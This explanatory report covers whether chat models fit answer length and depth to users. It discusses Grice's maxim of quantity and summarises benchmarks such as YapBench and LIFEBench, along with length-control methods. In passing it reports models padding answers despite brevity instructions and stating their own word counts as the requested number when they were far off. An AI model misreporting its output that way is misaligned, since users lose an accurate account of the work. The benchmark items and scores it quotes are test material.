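# Do language models fit the length and detail of their answers to the user?

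## What does it mean for an answer to fit the length and depth a user needs?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Developers have adapted some of these models into chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions and follow requests. People of every age and profession ask them questions, often in the same words, but may need quite different answers. An answer fits a user when it has the length and depth they need and uses language they can follow.

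Models do not always manage this. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, adapted its answers to different kinds of user, and found that it did so unevenly. Length and level of detail were among its weak points, and its answers were often too simple or too wordy. The paper gives "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" as an example of a question whose good answer depends on who asks it. Suppose a nine-year-old, a hospital nurse and a microbiologist each type it. The lengths below are only illustrations.

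| Asker | What the answer should contain | Language | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Bacteria are tiny living things; antibiotics damage parts that bacteria need and that our own cells lack or build differently | Everyday words, perhaps a comparison | 80 words |
| Nurse | The main drug classes and what each attacks (cell wall, protein production, DNA copying); which kill bacteria and which only halt their growth; why none works on viruses | Clinical terms, with the biochemistry explained | 200 words |
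| Microbiologist | Molecular targets such as penicillin-binding proteins and DNA gyrase; how resistance arises at each; what remains in dispute about how the cell dies | Specialist terms, undefined | 500 words |

### Length, level of detail and language complexity

Length is how much text the user sees, measured in words, characters or tokens (the words and pieces of words that models read and write). It excludes the hidden reasoning that many recent models produce before answering. Level of detail, or depth, is how many relevant facts, steps and qualifications an answer gives, whatever its length. Language complexity is how hard the wording is to follow.

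Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, measured length, information and jargon separately. They measured length in characters, information by the number of independent facts the language model GPT-4.1 found in each text, and jargon by the share of words missing from a standard list of 3,000 familiar English words. The fact count is an imperfect measure of depth because it includes facts the reader didn't need.

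An answer's length, detail and use of jargon often rise and fall together. In *ELI-Why* (2025), the explanations that GPT-4 wrote for more educated audiences had longer sentences and took longer to read. Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, mostly from research backgrounds, a slider for the complexity of answers on unfamiliar topics. When they turned it down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted less text.

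But length and depth are only loosely linked. This 18-word sentence would suit the microbiologist: "Penicillin blocks the enzymes that cross-link the bacterial cell wall, so the wall weakens and the cell bursts." A version for the child might be: "Bacteria have a tough wall around them, a bit like the shell of an egg. Penicillin stops them from mending the wall. The wall gets weak, water rushes in, and the bacteria burst." This version is longer, at 33 words, but leaves out the enzymes and the cross-linking.

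Text simplification researchers call adding such explanations elaborative simplification. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, collected about 1,300 cases from news articles that professional editors had rewritten for younger readers. In one, an article about mummies mentions arteries, and the simplified version adds, "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body." Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023), in *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, treat each addition as the answer to an implicit question, here "What is an artery?" The nurse already knows what an artery is, so the same sentence would only slow her down.

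Short text can also be hard to read. In *Not too long do read* (2025), language models' very brief summaries of scientific papers scored as harder to read than the papers' own abstracts on all seven readability formulas. The suggested cause is dense jargon.

A long answer can also contain little. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four recent models answer 363 questions about the code that defines digital circuits. Nineteen engineers then compared the models' answers with the human answers that the original askers had accepted. They found unnecessary background, summaries or other padding in 69.1% of the model answers, and judged that 49.0% did not fully cover the accepted answer. At least 18% were therefore both padded and incomplete. Hu and colleagues note that an accepted answer is not always the only good one, so an "incomplete" answer is not necessarily wrong.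 In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a "builder" model had to act on messages from another model. The correlation between a message's length and the builder's success was small throughout, and the shortest messages were not reliably worse.

A model can adjust an answer's length to the audience without consistently adjusting the number of facts or the share of jargon. Panigrahi and August asked models for five versions of each answer, for audiences ranging from college students to senior researchers. GPT-5.1's text grew longer at every step up in expertise for 98% of the questions, but the number of facts grew at every step for only 32%, and the share of jargon for only 5%.

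### The ordinary human standard

People have a working rule for how much to say, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity in his 1967 Harvard lectures, the source of Grice (1975). A speaker should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* places the maxim under a broader principle, that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the talk calls for at that stage. Grice's example is a person mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. *Not What, But How* (2026) points out that a maxim is a norm a response can meet or fail, whereas length only describes the response. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) applies the maxim to conversations with AI systems and acknowledges that "sufficient" and "unnecessary" leave room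 for judgement. Knowing who is asking removes most of that uncertainty. Five hundred words on penicillin-binding proteins are too many for the child but about right for the microbiologist.

### How a need reaches the model

Unlike a helper at the car, who can see the engine, a chat model has only the text it is given. A user's need can appear in that text in three ways.

The user may give a length instruction, an explicit request for a size such as "in 50 words" or "at most 200 words", which anyone can check by counting. A length instruction doesn't specify depth. The child and the microbiologist could both ask for 50 words and should still get different answers.

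The user may state a fact about themselves, such as "I'm a nurse" or "I'm nine". The model then has to decide how much to write, which facts to include and what vocabulary to use, and there is no fixed rule for doing this. What people need depends on their situation at the time as well as on who they are. The nurse may be drafting a leaflet for patients, and Panigrahi and August mention a professor who wants a simple definition of a term from the professor's own field.

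A user may also leave clues about their background without stating it. Asking how medicine kills "germs" suggests a layperson, while mentioning beta-lactam rings suggests a specialist. An earlier message about a ward round or a request for homework help would also be a clue. Clues are weaker evidence than direct statements, because many doctors also say "germs".

The bare antibiotics question has almost no clues in it. Malaviya and colleagues call such a question underspecified because it leaves out something the answerer would need to know. The missing pieces, which they call contextual attributes, include features of the answer, such as its length, level of detail, format and intended audience, and features of the user, such as expertise, age group and profession. Open-ended questions of this sort made up about three quarters of the benchmark queries they sampled. When a question comes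 without context, the model gives its default response, and the user can accept it or ask again. In Panigrahi and August's study, 7 of the 16 participants sent a follow-up message specifying the level of complexity they wanted.

### How a model comes to stop writing

Most chat models write one token at a time. At each step, the model uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. One token marks the end of the text, and the answer is essentially complete once the software picks it. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes this process mathematically.

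At every token, the model thus either stops or continues. Suppose it has just explained to the child how the wall bursts. If the answers it learned from usually went on to discuss resistance at that point, the end marker gets a low probability and a paragraph on resistance follows. This procedure includes no target word count. Operators can set a maximum length. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, set one of 2,000 tokens in their tests and note that it only cuts off a model that is still writing, without changing what the model writes up to that point.

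Length is a learned habit rather than a plan fixed in advance, but a model's internal state holds some information about the length of its answer before the first word appears. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal state of several models just after they had read a prompt, and trained small networks, called probes, to predict from it how many tokens the answer would have. The predictions followed the true lengths closely for models adapted to chat, and less closely for the same models before that adaptation. *LARFT* (2026) likewise recovers the final length from the state at the first generated token. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) traces some of this to the end marker. Networks that learned to predict the marker came to track the length of their text internally, in a way that otherwise identical networks did not.

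Dong and colleagues call what they found planning, which may be too strong a word for length. Some prompts regularly get long answers, so a probe can predict length by detecting the kind of prompt. When the researchers asked the models to estimate how long their answers would be, the unadapted models' estimates had almost no relation to the actual lengths, and most chat versions did only slightly better. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found real planning over short distances, as when a model writes "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Even the larger models they studied seldom planned far ahead, although the largest had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model's internal state seems to encode an expected length, but the answer can still exceed it. *Length Value Model* (2026) addresses the lack of a token-by-token model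 of how much text remains by supplying one as an add-on.

DiffusionGemma is a diffusion model, which drafts all positions of its answer together and refines them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a request to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one round, the model had already marked every position after the 55th as empty, though most of the words were still undecided. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

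### How training forms the habit

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Given a question about antibiotics, it may well produce four more questions, as if continuing a page of exam exercises. Post-training is everything developers do next to make the model helpful. They usually start by training it to imitate example answers, and it picks up the typical length and tone of those answers.

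Developers next collect preference data, a large set of comparisons in which a person, or another language model acting as an LLM judge, marks the better of two answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use this data to train a reward model, a separate model whose scores are meant to predict which answers people would prefer. The chat model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

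In both methods the end marker is part of the answer, so if the preferred answers tend to stop later, the model learns to stop later, even though nobody set a length as the goal. Poddar and colleagues found that the mix of core answer, explanation and filler was similar within a model family but differed between families. They took this as a sign that the training setup matters more than the model's size.

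Preference data also do not show how far each answer was from what the user wanted, because a comparison records only which answer was better. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) note this limit in ranking-based measures generally in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. Raters often do not know who the user was, but they still have to choose between, for example, two answers to the antibiotics question. Malaviya and colleagues argue that such choices can be arbitrary. Their experiments concern the evaluation of models, but the comparisons used in training have the same form. A choice made with an average adult in mind therefore also affects the answers that the child and the microbiologist receive.

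### Calibration to the user

Calibration to the user means how closely the length and depth of a model's answers follow what users want, from brief answers to long, detailed ones. (In statistics, calibration instead means how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies.) The three askers wanted 80, 200 and 500 words. Here are three imaginary models that answer them.

| Model | Child wants 80 | Nurse wants 200 | Microbiologist wants 500 |
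|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 80 | 200 | 500 |
| Fixed default | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Partial adaptation | 170 | 230 | 380 |

All three models write 260 words on average, which is also the average of what the users want, so a test that compared only averages would pass all three. The fixed default works tolerably for the nurse and badly for the other two. Partial adaptation puts the answers in the right order of length but makes their lengths too similar, so the child still gets more than twice the text she can use and the microbiologist gets too little. This is how some users can complain that a model is wordy while others complain that its answers are thin. A table for depth would count relevant facts instead of words, and a model could do well on one table and badly on the other.

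Chang and colleagues measure such misses by dividing the overshoot or undershoot by the size of the change the user asked for, and call the result miscalibration. If we treat 260 words as the starting point, the microbiologist asked for 240 more and the partly adapting model added 120, a miscalibration of 0.5. They count unrequested changes in other properties separately, as side effects. Their experiments were on rewriting existing texts, where misses are easier to measure because the starting point is given. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to make a text harder to read, it tended to make the text more formal too. It also missed by more when a request went against the usual pairing, such as harder but less formal (a median error of 0.535, against 0.404 for requests that followed the pairing). A microbiologist who wants the full mechanism in 50 words is also asking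 for something that goes against the usual pairing, and so is a child who wants a long story about it in easy words.

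## How much do chat models write when a short answer would do?

Fit is easiest to check on requests where almost everyone wants the same short answer. For example, a child and an English professor who ask who wrote *1984* both need only a name. Over-generation is any text beyond the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* with a set of test prompts called YapBench. Their ranking covers 62 models but has 76 entries, because some models appear twice, with reasoning switched on and off.

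### How YapBench counts excess text

YapBench has 304 English prompts in three categories. For each prompt, the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest sufficient answer, and trimmed it until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear. They rewrote or dropped prompts whose baselines caused repeated disagreement.

| Category | Prompts | Example | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or ambiguous input | 60 | ":):):)" | "Could you clarify your question?" |
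| Single-fact question | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" |
| One-line coding task | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" | `wc -l file.txt` |

The score for one answer is the number of characters it runs past the baseline:

excess = max(0, L − B)

L is the length of the model's answer, and B is the length of the baseline. An answer shorter than the baseline scores 0. Length is measured in characters because models divide text into tokens differently, and it excludes formatting marks and hidden reasoning.

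"George Orwell" has 13 characters, including the space. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, an excess of 12. The longer reply "George Orwell, the English novelist and essayist, wrote 1984 and published it in 1949." has 86, an excess of 73.

The researchers rank models by the YapIndex, which is the average of a model's median excess in each of the three categories. GPT-5.2, for example, had medians of 190, 49.5 and 21, which average 86.8. Using medians keeps a few very long answers from dominating the score, and weighting the categories equally makes the 60 ambiguous prompts count as much as the 126 factual ones.

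Each prompt started a new conversation without a system prompt, the instructions that companies usually place before a user's first message. The scores therefore describe the models' default responses, which may differ from what people see in products such as ChatGPT.

### What the models wrote

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, ranked first with the lowest YapIndex, 22.7 characters, or about four excess words. GPT-5.2 ranked ninth, with about 15 excess words. Scores in the middle of the ranking are near 274 characters, or roughly 45 words, and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, ranked last at 1,427 characters. Small differences in rank mean little, since GPT-5.2's score has a margin of error of about 17 characters either way.

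| Model | Ambiguous input | Single facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 231 | 125 | 643.5 | 333.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

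Many models are terse in one category and wordy in another. GPT-5 gave the shortest factual answers of all 76 entries, but on ambiguous input it wrote about 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Grok 4.1 Fast was brief on code and ambiguous input but added about 40 words when answering a simple factual question. Almost all of GPT-4o's excess length was in its coding answers.

The kind of extra text also varied. On ambiguous input, models tended to guess what the user wanted. When the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash listed the number's appearances in fiction, chemistry, baseball and computing. When it was "1", DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mentioned asking for clarification, then settled on facts about the number one because the reply should be helpful. Borisov and colleagues see this as a habit of offering substance even when there is nothing to go on, rather than a gap in knowledge. On coding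 tasks, the extra text was mostly material added around the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a request for a single Git command with the command, an explanation, sample output and a list of variants. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote more than 300 words, including a closing summary.

Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on the visible answer. GPT-5.2's index rose slightly, from 86.8 to 89.8. DeepSeek-V3.2's fell by about half, from 426.2 to 215, while Qwen-Plus's about tripled, from 267.3 to 800.3.

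The researchers also calculated the cost of the extra text, which was highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. A single user asking simple questions therefore loses mainly reading time, but the money matters to a company that handles millions of such questions.

### What the score leaves out

The researchers chose the baselines themselves, and they give the freezing point of water in Celsius as "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. This two-character difference hardly matters for a model that overshoots by 300 characters, but it would matter more for GPT-5, which overshoots by 8.5.

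YapBench also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. Borisov and colleagues reason that almost any chat model can handle the factual and coding prompts, which is fair for most of those prompts. But the formula would give a perfect score to the wrong answer "Aldous Huxley" for "Who wrote 1984?", because it has 13 characters, the same as "George Orwell".

A more serious limit is that every YapBench prompt calls for a short answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models give more detail when it is needed. A model that answered everything in three words would get the best score, even though it would be useless to a microbiologist who wants 500 words on antibiotics. YapBench's developers plan to add a control set of tasks where detail is useful.

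So GPT-3.5 Turbo may have come first because it fitted the length of its answers to these prompts or because it was brief about everything. Results from Poddar and colleagues count somewhat against the second explanation. They gave 12 models five sets of mostly factual questions, with reference answers that averaged from 4 tokens in the shortest set to 68 in the longest. The average length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rose with each increase in the reference average, from 13 tokens to 78. But none of the sets needed a really long answer.

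Most of the other models wrote at least three times as much as the references, and the Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 models often wrote more than ten times as much. Two of the researchers then took 500 answers from ten models and labelled the text by what it contributed. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, additional information that might help 21%, explanation 11.5%, and pleasantries such as "I hope that helps!" 5%. About 18% was irrelevant, much of it from small models that few people would choose today. About a fifth of the answers began with something other than the core answer, usually a conversational opening.

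Newer models also write too much on questions that need a substantial answer. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), legal experts' reference answers averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 and GPT-5.5 about 990, while GPT-5.4-mini, at about 350, was the only model to fall below the experts. The extra length came largely from headings, background law and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points. Models with longer answers tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7), but this probably reflects their general ability, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with some of the shortest answers.

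### Have default answers grown longer?

Although a 2023 model ranks best on YapBench, the benchmark gives only weak evidence that newer chat models are wordier. Among the 57 models with known release dates, Borisov and colleagues found that newer ones had more excess text, but the correlation was 0.21. Release date would then account for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation that small among 57 models could easily be chance.

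Individual companies' models show no common direction either. OpenAI's main models got much wordier and then partly recovered:

| OpenAI model | YapIndex |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 252.5 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 168 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 111.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 |

Z.AI's models went from 1,427 (GLM-4.5) to 930.7 (GLM-4.6) to 66.3 (GLM-4.7). Google's Flash models fell from 326.5 to 210.5 between versions 2.0 and 2.5, then rose to 339.3 in version 3. Such large changes from one version to the next suggest that length depends heavily on choices in post-training, where preference data can reward longer answers.

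The research organisation Epoch AI estimated a much steeper trend. Its 2025 figures, cited in the DatologyAI team's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), show the average output of models without hidden reasoning growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. This is weak evidence about the length of replies to everyday questions, because the figures are for benchmark questions. Many of those need working, which a model without hidden reasoning has to include in its answer.

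Hidden reasoning may have shortened some visible answers. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-4.1's median first answer to one set of multiple-choice questions was 1,432 characters long. GPT-5's median was between 184 and 385 characters, depending on the reasoning setting, and was shortest at the highest setting. That would fit a model working through the questions in its hidden reasoning instead of in its answers, though GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, wrote slightly more at the highest setting than at the lowest.

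For models released in 2026, most of the evidence on default length comes from the companies themselves. In March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promised fewer unnecessary caveats in ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI replaced that model in May, and its *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) described the successor as less verbose without a loss of substance. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reported that the new model used 30.2% fewer words. According to Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI claimed a cut of roughly that size only "in certain scenarios", which does not establish an average over all chats.

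Anthropic's models seem to have moved the other way. Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a developer guide, says the model matches the length of its answers to how complex it judges the task to be, usually writing short answers for simple lookups and much longer ones for open-ended analysis. The guide for the next version, Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, warns that default answers are longer than those of previous Opus models, and that files the model writes are often longer too. Lowering its effort setting reduces hidden reasoning but does not reliably shorten the answer. Neither company gives measurements in these documents, but Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate a drawback of its own product, whereas OpenAI was advertising an improvement.

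### Extra words when a model is unsure

YapBench's prompts are easy and don't include a request for brevity. Models also add words when a question is hard and the user has asked for a short answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) named this verbosity compensation, which they define as giving an answer that could be shorter without losing information, despite an instruction to be concise. They compare it to the way people hesitate and talk around a question when they are unsure.

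The study tested 14 models on about 2,400 questions, most of them about long documents such as research papers, novels and film scripts. Every correct answer was at most three words long. The prompt asked for three words, with no explanation and no repetition of the question. Any answer of more than three tokens counted as verbose, so a "verbose" answer may be only five words long.

Roughly a third of all answers crossed this threshold. The rate ranged from 14% for Llama 3 70B to about half for two models from the French company Mistral. The paper's headline figure of 50.4% for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on the questions about novels and film scripts. GPT-4o averaged 29.4% over all five question sets. Some answers repeated the question or listed several candidates to raise the chance of including the right one. Others were vague, such as "It is very large" in response to a question about the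 size of a dataset.

Verbose answers were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. This measure favors longer answers because each added word may match, but concise answers still scored 12 percentage points higher on average, and 20 points higher on the questions about research papers. There were exceptions, such as one set of questions on which Claude 3 Haiku's verbose answers scored 9 points higher than its concise ones.

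The extra words added almost nothing to recall. Cutting Llama 3 8B's verbose answers to their first four tokens lowered recall on the research-paper questions only from 44.9% to 43.1%.

To find out whether uncertainty was linked to longer answers, the researchers looked at the probabilities the models gave to their tokens. For a model that did not reveal these, they looked at how much repeated answers to the same question differed. In all four models they examined, uncertainty rose with the length of the answer, most sharply at around three tokens.

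One of their examples shows how this could happen. A question asked for the average sentence length in a dataset, and the correct answer was 15.5. Llama 3 8B assigned a 48% probability to starting with "Average" and only 18% to starting with "15". It started with "Average", a safe word that cannot be an answer alone, and produced "Average sentence length: 16.5 words", which was wrong and longer than requested. On a question it could answer confidently, it assigned 98% to the first token of the correct number and stopped after two words.

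This does not prove that wordiness causes errors, since a hard question can lead to both. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models wrote least on questions they always got right and most on questions they always got wrong, though it studied the length of reasoning as well as answers. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) comes closer to ruling out difficulty as the explanation. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each combination of model and task instruction, then compared the conversations that had the shortest replies with those that had the longest. On five of six kinds of task, performance was 10–50% higher with the shortest replies. The researchers suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which cause confusion later in the conversation.

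*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested eleven models that work with both images and text, and found that each model's longest replies were less accurate than its shortest. When the evidence arrived over several turns, accuracy fell steadily as replies got longer. When the models received all the evidence at once, replies of middling length were the most accurate, averaging 58.9%, compared with 55.8% for the shortest fifth and 40.8% for the longest fifth. Some of the length in that case was useful reasoning, which cutting every reply would have removed. The paper instead recommends treating a reply that is unusually long for that model on that question as a warning that the model may be missing evidence.

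## Can models keep to a length they are given?

When a user specifies a length, the model only has to meet it and doesn't have to judge how much the user needs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested 26 models on such requests in *LIFEBench* (2025).

The researchers used 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open-ended questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long texts to summarize. They gave each task ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and for each length they asked for exactly, at most or at least that many. This made 10,800 requests.

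### How LIFEBench scores a miss

Length deviation (LD) is the miss as a share of the target:

LD = (actual length − target) / target

If the target is 256 words, an answer of 320 words has a deviation of +25% and an answer of 192 words has one of −25%. The two would cancel out in an average, so the researchers also convert each deviation into a length score between 0 and 100. For exact targets, the formulas are:

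- too long: score = 100 × e^(−2 × LD)
- too short: score = 100 × e^(5 × LD)

The 320-word answer scores 100 × e^(−0.5), or about 61, and the 192-word answer scores 100 × e^(−1.25), or about 29. The researchers penalize short answers more heavily because a user can delete extra text but would have to write missing text. This reasoning suits someone drafting an article, but someone reading an explanation has usually read the extra text before finding out it wasn't needed.

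With "at most", any answer within the limit scores 100, and with "at least", any answer that reaches the target does.

### Results by target and type of instruction

For exact targets, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. A score of 60 corresponds to an answer about 26% too long or 10% too short. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, came first with 75.4. The table gives scores for exact targets, and the average covers all ten lengths.

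| Model | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 58 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 67 | 69 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 55.4 | 32.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |

Models wrote both more and less than they were asked to. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at 1,024 words because it wrote about 50% more than the prompt asked for. At 8,192 words, 15 of the 26 models averaged less than half the requested length, and no model reached a score of 40. Summaries were the hardest task for 19 models. Most models wrote more in Chinese than in English for the same target.

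Models kept to limits more easily than they hit exact targets. Nineteen models averaged above 90 when given a maximum length, but only six did when given a minimum. Scores for maximum lengths are high partly because a model can meet a long limit by writing little. GPT-4o scored 100 when asked for at most 8,192 words and 1.9 when asked for at least 8,192.

Newer models still miss exact word counts, though often by very little. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked simple questions and requested answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, gave the exact number of words 49.5% of the time, with an average error of 0.71 words. An error that small hardly matters to a reader, though it does matter if the answer has to fit a form field with a word limit.

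The phrasing of the request affected how often models succeeded. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" means the same as "Answer using exactly N words", but it cut the success rate to 28.9% and raised the average error to almost three words. Negative wording is only part of the cause, because in a comparison of nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end also lowered success, from 54.9% to 36.7%.

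*Length Value Model* includes a version of LIFEBench that sets targets in tokens, from 32 to 1,024, instead of words. On exact targets, GPT-5.4 scored 37.4 without reasoning and 47.8 with it, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.5 and 53.2. Few users would ask for a number of tokens, and these scores are not comparable with the scores for words. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the other 2026 models scored 99 or more when the target was a minimum but about 52 to 73 when it was a maximum, so most of the answers that missed their targets must have been too long.

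### Why models miss the number

A model has no word counter, and its tokens do not correspond exactly to words. Its internal state holds only a rough estimate of the answer's length.

*LIFEBench* asked each model to end its answer with the number of words it had written. The reported counts were closer to the requested length than the real counts were. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small model, reported the requested number even when its answer was far from that length. Models that reported their lengths more accurately, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also did better on the main test.

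*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three small open models could judge the length of their own writing. The researchers had the models write 1,000 summaries of government reports, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens, then showed each model its own summaries and asked how long they were. The errors, measured in tokens, grew with the length of the text. That would happen even if a model were always off by the same percentage, so this alone does not prove that models count less accurately as texts get longer. The models that estimated length better also controlled it better, at least within the Qwen3 family. Llama 3.1 8B counted words better than tokens and also kept closer to word targets, missing by 33 words on average compared with 109 tokens.

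A model can use hidden reasoning to count its words. In one *LIFEBench* example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to retell a story in 16 words. It drafted a sentence, numbered every word, found only 15, and tried again until it had 16, using 466 words of reasoning. This method is impractical for an answer of 8,192 words, and reasoning did not reliably help overall. *LIFEBench* contains six pairs of related models, each pair having one model with reasoning and one without. On exact targets, the reasoning model was 2 to 6 points better in three pairs, level in one, and 4 to 7 points worse in two.

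### Giving the model a count

If models miss a target length because they lose track of how much they have written, an ordinary program can count for them. Xiao and colleagues paused the model after each sentence, inserted a short note with the length so far, and let it continue. If the target is 150 words and the note gives 120, the model can finish in a sentence or two without estimating its length.

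On the government reports, this cut Qwen3-8B's average miss from 61 words to 21. The share of summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, and an LLM judge's quality ratings hardly changed. On general questions, the average miss fell from 46 words to 21, but the quality rating dropped from 8.06 to 7.50. Xiao and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave a worse answer in trying to hit the target length. Further training on answers with the notes included reduced the average miss to 14 words and restored the quality.

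*Length Value Model* adds a component that predicts how much text will remain after each possible next token and favors tokens likely to bring the answer to the target length. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for exact token targets from 30.9 to 64.8 in a single pass, but generation took 1.9 times as long.

*LARFT*, from March 2026, instead trains the model to do without outside help. It combines two exercises. In the first, the model writes answers to requests with a stated length and earns a reward that depends on how close it came:

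reward = max(0, 1 − |actual length − target| / target)

For a target of 200 words, answers of 150 and 250 words both receive a reward of 0.75. This reward depends on the length the user asked for, unlike the length penalties some developers use to make answers shorter in general. In the second exercise, the model is given one of its own answers and has to give its word count. The true count is easy to compute, so even an answer that badly misses its target length provides a correct counting example. The counting exercise carries most weight early in training and is then phased out.

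On LIFEBench targets below 4,000 words, the full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 53.8 to 80.6 and cut its average length deviation from 31% to 11%. The length reward alone raised the score to 70.9. Across four small models, scores on general tests fell by 1.45 points on average, although Llama 3.1 8B lost 8 points on school mathematics.

Training on the counting exercise alone barely changed the models' length scores. Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 40.9 to 40.7. When the researchers then added the length reward, these models gained about 4 points more than models that had never practiced counting. A model also has to learn to use the count while it writes, so the link that Xiao and colleagues found does not mean that better counting alone will make a model write to length.

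### A cap leaves room for choice

Users often give a maximum instead of an exact number. "At most 200 words" permits an answer of 190 words and also one of 20, so the model still has to choose a length. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, show how eight models made that choice. They asked 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with five different caps and with no cap. These are the average lengths in words for four of the caps and for no cap:

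| Model | Cap of 50 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 200 | Cap of 1,000 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 94 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 96 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 92 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 92 | 168 | 587 | 382 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43 | 86 | 163 | 571 | 373 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 88 | 146 | 612 | 393 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41 | 83 | 143 | 442 | 317 |
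| Grok 4 | 36 | 63 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

The models' average answer lengths were all below the caps, though individual answers may have gone over. Under the short caps, most models used most of the words allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-4o averaged at least 93% of a 200-word cap, while Grok 4 used little more than half. Under the 1,000-word cap, averages ranged from 280 to 881 words, all consistent with the instruction.

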